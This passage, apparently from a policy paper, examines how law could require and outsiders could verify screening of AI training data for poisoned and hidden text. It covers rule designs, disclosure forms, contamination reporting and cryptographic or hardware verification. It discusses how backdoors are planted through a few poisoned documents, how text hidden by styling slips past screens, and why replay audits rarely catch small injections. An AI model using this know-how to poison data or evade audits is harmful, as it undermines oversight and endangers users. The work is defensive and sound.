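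A recommended technique can quickly become outdated. In May 2025, NSA guidance recommended adding clean training data to outnumber a few poisoned examples. Later that year, Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data hardly weakened their backdoors. If a law had copied the recommendation, developers would now have to spend money on a defence that does little against this kind of attack.

A rule on invisible characters is worth having because it closes off an easy way to hide text from human reviewers. But it shouldn't be the whole duty, because even a well-written rule would push attackers towards other methods, such as white text on a white background.

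### A performance rule

A performance rule sets a required result and leaves the method to the developer. It might require a screen to catch 99% of the text hidden by each of 20 methods, as measured by a test that plants known examples in the data. The rule would also need to limit false alarms in each language.

The duty could set a minimum recall, which is the share of hidden text that screening must catch. This would suit text hidden by styling, because developers could choose between rendering pages, checking their markup and using better tools once they exist. The minimum would be hard to set because the recall a developer needs varies with the attack.

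Developers might also be unable to afford to meet a 99% requirement. A developer that renders one web page in a thousand will miss most text hidden by styling unless its selection rules happen to pick the right pages. To catch 99%, it might have to render nearly every page. For these methods, we would at first require developers to run a seeded test and report the result, without requiring a particular score. A regulator could set a minimum later, once it knew what good screens achieve and cost.

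A performance rule can keep the same wording for decades, but its test has to change. A public body would have to add new hiding methods and replace old seeds before developers tuned their software to them. If that body ran out of funding, developers would go on scoring 99% on an obsolete test. Small projects would also need help, perhaps a free public kit made from retired seeds.

### Reasonable care and a safe harbour

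The third option is to require reasonable care against poisoned data, given the known methods, the cost of precautions and the possible harm. This is the best choice for poison that is fully visible, because there is no reliable way to find it. It is also close to the "best-effort" approach of the NSA guidance. The wording can stay the same as methods change, since a court can ask what was reasonable when the developer trained the model. But a developer has to guess beforehand what a court would consider reasonable, and a small one may not be able to afford lawyers.

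A safe harbour reduces that uncertainty by protecting companies that take specified steps. Ohio has had one for data security since 2018. A company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. When NIST revises the framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

Under a safe harbour for hidden text, courts could presume that a developer took reasonable care if it scanned every code point, ran a seeded test and reported the results, kept its records and acted on what it found. The protection should not cover a developer that ignored a warning or lied about its results. The safe harbour would matter mainly in US negligence cases, because product liability in the EU does not depend on whether the developer took care.

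The main drawback of a safe harbour is that injured people may go without compensation when a protected developer's screen fails. Companies also have little reason to do more than the safe harbour requires, so an outdated one could discourage better practice. To prevent this, the law could protect a model only if its developer met the standard in force when training began, and make the safe harbour expire after a few years unless lawmakers renew it.

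We would combine the designs. The duty would set a fixed rule for characters, require a reported test for styled text, and require reasonable care for everything else. Its safe harbour would cover only hidden text. Poisoned text that is fully visible should stay outside the safe harbour, because passing a character scan doesn't show that a changelog is true.

### What to disclose, and to whom

NSA recommends two kinds of certificate. Curators should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it, but no curator of a billion web pages could be confident of that. Model developers should certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data. This second certificate is easier to sign, but it gives developers a reason not to screen, because a developer that never looked could sign truthfully.

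Both certificates could give buyers false assurance. A disclosure should instead state what the developer checked, what it found and what the screen cannot detect. ETSI's standard already requires something similar for security threats in general. If a developer identifies a threat it cannot resolve, it must tell the companies that operate the system, and they must tell their users.

Disclosing which broad kinds of hiding a screen covers would help attackers only a little. An attacker who learns that a developer never renders pages knows to hide text with styling. But there are few broad kinds of hiding, and an attacker without that information can try them all by dividing the poisoned documents among them. Customers, meanwhile, need to know which kinds the screen covers. More specific information, such as the exact thresholds and the hiding method the screen catches least often, would help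 an attacker more, so developers could give it only to regulators and to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

The disclosure could be part of a software bill of materials, a structured list of the components in a piece of software. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for AI systems' bills of materials. They include a digital signature from whoever wrote the list, hashes of the model files, and any earlier models the model was derived from. The elements also cover the identity and provenance of datasets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, and how sensitive the data is, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

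A software bill of materials (SBOM) can list an AI system's datasets without showing whether anyone screened them, so each dataset listed would need a link to a screening record. The format is likely to change, since ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects revisions as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A law should therefore specify the required information and leave the file format to standards bodies.

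### When to report contamination

ETSI's standard warns that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It recommends that developers record the address of each web page and when they collected it, so that they can check whether their data contains a reported attack. At about 150 bytes per page, a record of a billion pages would take up 150 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The standard also requires developers to have a plan for incidents but sets no deadline for reporting them.

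A reporting duty would work better if it covered only hidden text that appears designed to change a model's behaviour and unexplained sequences that recur across unrelated sources. Most hidden text is harmless, so a duty to report all of it would produce mostly useless reports.

A developer that finds hidden text before training can remove the documents that contain it and give their addresses and hashes to the dataset's publisher, which can warn other users. If a model has already trained on the text, the developer should test the model and tell the regulator within, say, 30 days, even if the test finds nothing.

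The most urgent case is a released model that responds to the trigger. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A backdoor takes longer to confirm, so a deadline of 72 hours after confirmation might be more realistic. The developer would tell the regulator and the companies that use the model, and those companies could then block the trigger in their input.

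Publishing the trigger immediately would let anyone use it, so the public report could wait until the companies using the model had a filter or a replacement model. This does not work well for models that anyone can download, because the developer may not know who has a copy and can reach everyone who does only by telling the public, including attackers. We would still publish in that case, after a short delay to prepare a filter, because users cannot block a trigger they don't know about.

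### A model disclosure

The following disclosure is for an invented model. The fields for sources, collection times and hashes are based on ETSI's recommendations, and the signature field comes from the G7 list. The other fields are our suggestions.

| Field | Example entry | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Example Model 2.1, pretraining data only | Public |
| Author | Example AI, signed on 3 March 2027 | Public |
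| Sources | 1.2 billion web pages collected from January to June 2026, and 40 million documents bought as plain text | Public; addresses, collection times and hashes to the regulator |
| Character scan | All documents, after text extraction, with Unicode 18.0 tables | Public |
| Rendering | 1 million web pages; none of the purchased documents, because the originals were not available | Public |
| Action taken | Removed characters from 3.1 million documents, dropped 12,000 documents, and had a person review 800 | Public |
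| Effect on languages | Altered or dropped 0.25% of documents overall; highest in Sinhala, at 1.9%, now under investigation | Public |
| Seeded test | 20 hiding methods with 600 seeds each, February 2027 | Public |
| Test results | At least 99% caught for each of 12 character methods; 34% for the weakest of 8 styling methods | Regulator, and customers in confidence |
| Limits | Most styled text may escape the screen, which also cannot detect visible poison or show that the model has no backdoor | Public |
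| Deleted sequences | Kept until 2037; rights holders can ask about a mark at a listed address | Public |
| Contamination found since training | None as of 3 March 2027; next update due in September | Public |

The 34% is low because the developer rendered fewer than one web page in a thousand. A customer that needs more protection could ask for more rendering, choose another model or restrict what this one can do. The developer uses the "Limits" field to warn the public about the same weakness without naming the styling method that works best.

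A small project could fill in most of the table from its scanner's log. If the project relied on a publisher's scan, it could link to the publisher's record and give the matching hash. The G7 group asks authors to mark a missing version number as unknown. The same practice would be useful here, because a blank field could mean that nobody ran the check or that nobody recorded it.

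## How could an outsider verify that screening was done?

The signature on Example AI's disclosure shows who wrote it, but not whether it is true. To rely on the entry "All documents" under "Character scan", a customer or regulator needs evidence for four separate claims:

1. Example AI ran the screen.
2. It ran the screen on the data it actually used, and not on a sample or an earlier version.
3. The screen works.
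4. Example AI trained the model on the screened data.

An outsider's checks have to catch honest mistakes as well as lies. A company could thoroughly screen an old copy of the dataset. It could also screen the right copy but train on the original instead of the screened version, because an engineer gave the training software the wrong folder.

### Logs, code and repeated scans

The easiest evidence to obtain is the screening log and the program that produced it. An auditor can read the code to see which characters the scanner flags, and would notice, for example, if it ignored variation selectors. But the developer writes the log on its own machines, and a short script could generate a plausible one in minutes. The code the auditor reads may also differ from the code that ran.

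A log is harder to forge if someone else writes it. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), an engineer submits the data and settings to a separate platform, which runs the training and signs a record of the hashes. The engineer would then need the platform operator's help to fake the record.

An auditor can also run the screen on documents from the raw data and compare the results with the developer's. But most documents contain no hidden text, so they look the same whether or not the screen ran. If one document in 100 contains a suspicious character, a random sample of 300 will include only about three that can help show whether screening was done.

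An auditor can check for invisible characters by scanning the finished dataset, which is fast enough to do for every document. If the dataset contains no unexplained invisible characters, it hardly matters how the developer removed them. A character scan can't detect text hidden by styling, so for that the auditor has to render a sample of the stored HTML.

All these checks work only if the auditor has the dataset the model was trained on. A dishonest developer could hand over a clean copy and train on a different one.

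### Committing to a dataset

A cryptographic commitment prevents a developer from secretly changing the data after an auditor starts asking questions. The simplest one is a hash of the whole dataset, which the developer deposits with the auditor before training. But the auditor would need the entire dataset to check a single page. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing each page separately and combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left.

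Suppose a dataset has four pages with the hashes 412, 87, 655 and 230, and the museum's page is the second. As a toy rule, we combine two neighbouring hashes a and b by calculating 3a + 7b and keeping the last three digits:

first pair: 3 × 412 + 7 × 87 = 1,845, which gives 845

second pair: 3 × 655 + 7 × 230 = 3,575, which gives 575

root: 3 × 845 + 7 × 575 = 6,560, which gives 560

The developer deposits only the root, 560. When the auditor later asks for the museum's page, the developer supplies it with the numbers 412 and 575, and the auditor recalculates the root. If the developer had deleted the invisible "six" only after the request, the page would have a different hash, say 519, and the recalculated root would be 632.

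With this toy rule, a cheat could easily find another page that leads to 560. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce 256-bit numbers, and no one knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Doubling the dataset adds one hash to each proof, so a proof for one page in a billion needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

To let an auditor check the screening, the developer would commit to two Merkle trees, one for the raw data and one for the screened data. The auditor would then draw pages from the raw tree, run the screen on them and check that the results are in the screened tree. If the developer sorted the screened tree by web address, it could also prove that it dropped a page, by showing the two adjacent entries that the page would have been between.

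The developer must not be able to predict which pages the auditor will draw. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking training runs, derives its random choices from a number that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. An auditor could choose pages the same way.

A commitment binds the developer to a particular dataset, but it doesn't prove that the dataset is clean or that the trees are complete. A developer could leave an embarrassing source out of both trees and still train on it.

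### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in isolation from the rest of the computer and sign a statement about what they ran, a process called attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signature relies on a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. An outsider can therefore check which software the machine loaded without trusting its owner.

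*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this to datasets and language models. Its system hashes a dataset, runs a preprocessing program on it, hashes the result and signs both hashes together with a measurement of the software. A second attestation links the hash of a training dataset to the hash of the trained model. If the output hash in the first attestation matches the dataset hash in the second, the two together support every claim except that the screen works. The researchers did not test a scan for hidden text, but one could replace their preprocessing program.

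For a small dataset that fit in protected memory, attestation lengthened preprocessing from 237 to 238 seconds. When the data stayed on an ordinary disk, the time rose from 236 to 379 seconds because the system had to hash each record as it read it. Web-scale datasets would also stay on ordinary disks.

A "screen" that only copies its input to its output would still get a valid signature from the hardware, so someone has to review the code. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the connection to a computer's memory. This is a serious limitation when the developer owns the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that high physical security "could take several years" to achieve.

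The outsider must also trust the manufacturer of the secure hardware. *Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests running the same audit on several makes of hardware, so that people can choose which one to trust. But a flaw in any one of them could then leak the secret data.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to train large models inside secure hardware. It proposes instead that the developer train normally, commit to hashes of intermediate states, and later have secure hardware recalculate selected parts. Screening should be easier to attest than training, because a character scan runs on ordinary processors and can handle one document at a time.

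### Linking the data to the model

The fourth claim is the hardest to verify. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named the problem proof of training data. They define it as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model. In their version, the developer hands over the data, the code, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier can then run three kinds of test.

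In the first test, the verifier restarts training from one checkpoint with the listed data and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences. The second test relies on a model being temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. In experiments with GPT-2, this effect was strongest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the text.

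The third test concerns the order of the documents. The developer has to derive the order, and the model's random starting values, from a seed calculated from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a random number the developer picks. Changing one character in one document changes the order completely.

This would make it difficult to lie about screening afterwards. If Example AI trained on the raw data and later claimed to have used screened data, it would have to produce a screened dataset that was created before training. Creating one in time would mean doing the screening it wanted to avoid.

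The second and third tests need 1.3% as much compute as the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the data. But Choi and colleagues warn that their methods miss small additions of data and cannot detect inserted backdoors. The tests would probably not catch an employee who slipped 250 poisoned documents into the data after the screen.

Later systems rerun parts of the training, and the developer cannot choose which parts. In *SciCheck*, the developer commits to its checkpoints before learning which segments a verifier will repeat. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee repeats the segments. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a fingerprint of the model and a hash of the data at every update, and reruns about 1% of the updates. In tests with models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer. The system almost always detected added, removed or substituted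 text in amounts that earlier studies had found were enough to poison a model.

In those tests, the changes were spread evenly over the training run. If a verifier reruns a random 1% of updates, the chance of repeating at least one of k altered updates is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

Example AI disclosed that its screen altered or dropped 0.25% of documents. With about 1,000 documents per update, more than 90% of updates would differ between the raw and the screened data, so replay would almost certainly catch a developer that trained on the raw data. If 250 poisoned documents were spread across 250 updates, replay would have a 92% chance of detecting the poisoning. But Souly and colleagues implanted a backdoor with about four batches made up entirely of poison, and with only four poisoned updates the chance of detection falls to 4%. Replay is therefore much better at exposing a developer that skipped its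 screen than one that secretly added a little poison.

Liu and Sharma's system also depends on a disguised program that signs the records on the developer's own machine. They describe it as an engineering assumption that the developer cannot forge or alter this program.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a version for training, which would show that a committed model came from correctly training on a committed dataset while keeping both secret. The outsider would not need to trust the developer, a chip maker or an auditor with access to the data.

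The obstacle is the time needed to generate proofs. Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, even though the step changes only a small adapter. At that ratio, proving a one-month training run would take the same hardware 83 years. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) is more optimistic, although it focuses mainly on checking how much computing a developer used.

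A narrower claim takes less computation to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well a committed model predicts text that an auditor chooses after the commitment. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove. The proof does not show how the developer trained the model, but an auditor could use it to test for hidden text. If the model predicts a supposedly deleted sequence much better than similar random ones, it was probably trained on that sequence.

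A developer might also prove that it ran the scan, which is a far simpler calculation than training. Xia and colleagues cite a system that took 463 seconds on a server processor to commit to about 268 million numbers and prove a statement about them. At that rate, with one number per character, a billion documents of 4,000 characters each would take one server about 80 days, or 100 servers less than a day. Looking up each character in Unicode's tables would add to that time, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long proving a whole scan takes.

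An auditor could screen a fine-tuning dataset and certify it. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes how to prove, without revealing the data, that an answer came from a model tuned on a dataset that an outside authority has certified.

The table compares four ways of linking a dataset to a model.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' tests | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus any reruns | A verifier who sees all the data and the model |
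| Liu and Sharma's records | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time | A signing program on the developer's machine |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues' attestation | 8 billion, fine-tuning only | Under 11% for common operations | Intel, NVIDIA and the physical security of the machines |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a fine-tuning step | 13 billion, adapter only | About 1,000 times the step itself | The cryptography |

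Every method in the table relies to some extent on cryptography, and the evidence may have to last for years. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the US government believes that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A developer could still protect old commitments by renewing them with newer algorithms before anyone breaks the original ones.

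### Seeded tests run by an auditor

None of these methods shows that the screen works. An auditor can test whether it does by planting hidden text in the data and measuring how much of it the screen catches, with enough planted examples of each hiding method to support a claim about recall. The auditor has to write the examples, because a developer could choose ones it knows its screen will catch.

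The developer could still cheat by running a more careful screen during the test than on the real data. To prevent this, the auditor can compare the hashes of the program and its settings in both runs. Attestation would make that comparison more reliable, because the hardware would supply the hashes.

In a stricter test, the auditor would put the seeds on ordinary websites before the developer crawls those sites, so that the seeds arrive like any other page. The auditor would later reveal the addresses, and the developer would use its two Merkle trees to prove what happened to each page. The test would need many seeds, because crawlers miss some pages and quality filters discard most of the rest. The seeds would also have to be harmless, because other developers' crawlers would collect them too.

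### Marks that other people have planted

Document owners can test one part of a developer's screening claim, that it removed all invisible characters, without the developer's permission. If the model answers an invisible cue with the matching reply, as in the experiment by Li, Eichler and colleagues, it was trained on invisible characters, and the claim was wrong about at least those owners' documents.

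The owner could try to cheat by testing many marks and presenting a lucky match. To rule this out, the researchers record a cryptographic commitment to the owner's mark when they assign it and compare its results with those of unused marks, which makes a positive result strong evidence.

A clean result is weak evidence, even after many attempts. If each prompt has a probability p of producing the reply, the chance that m independent prompts all fail is

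(1 − p)ᵐ

If p, the chance that a single prompt reveals the mark, is 1%, then 300 prompts would miss the mark only 5% of the time. But p may be practically zero for reasons unrelated to screening. The developer may never have collected the documents, a quality filter may have dropped them, or there may have been too few for the model to learn the mark. A filter on the model's output could also delete the reply before the owner sees it.

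A developer could remove the known marks but leave all other invisible characters in place. Li, Eichler and colleagues state that their method does not cover deliberate removal. The marks also provide no evidence about text hidden by styling.

### What an auditor may see

Most of these checks work best when the auditor can read everything, but training data can contain trade secrets, personal information and copyrighted works. Choi and colleagues assume a verifier that the developer trusts with all of its data, code and model weights. They suggest protecting this material by running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

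*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, similarly proposes examining random samples from committed records in isolated environments. It suggests zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative once they mature. A scan for hidden text could reveal even less of the data, because the auditor's program can report only code points and their positions, and show a person the full text only when it flags something.

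Working on the developer's premises also avoids making another copy of every copyrighted work. However, the commitments can reveal what is in the data. Anyone who has a copy of an article can calculate its hash, so if a developer published the hash of every page, authors could look up their own work. Many authors would welcome that, but a developer that expects lawsuits would not. The developer can prevent such searches by adding a secret random number to each page before hashing it, and can still reveal the number for any page the auditor selects.

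If someone asks a developer to erase their data under privacy law, the developer can keep the hash of the page but can no longer show the page to an auditor. The auditor should expect a few such gaps and count them, since a developer could falsely cite erasure to withhold any page it doesn't want seen.

### Who could do the checking now

The European Commission, which can now enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has the strongest powers. It can demand a provider's technical records and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model and its source code. It can fine a provider that supplies incorrect information up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

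The article on evaluations does not mention training data, so the Commission would probably have to request data or screening logs as further information. It could then check whether the provider described its data cleaning accurately. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, national authorities will have a clearer right, because the Act gives them full access to those systems' training data.

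In the United States, outside checks depend mainly on voluntary commitments. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. The agreement implements an accord they signed with President Trump in September, which he called "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

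The auditors' assignment does not explicitly include training data. As quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, they are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Those controls concern what models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not access technical systems in unintended ways. A backdoor that makes an agent download a malicious program would violate that requirement, so an auditor could reasonably ask how the company screens its data. The accord does not require the company to let the auditor inspect the data.

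The accord also sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, but the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those standards could require dataset commitments and seeded tests. Commitments would come too late for models that already exist, because a hash calculated now shows only what data the company has today.
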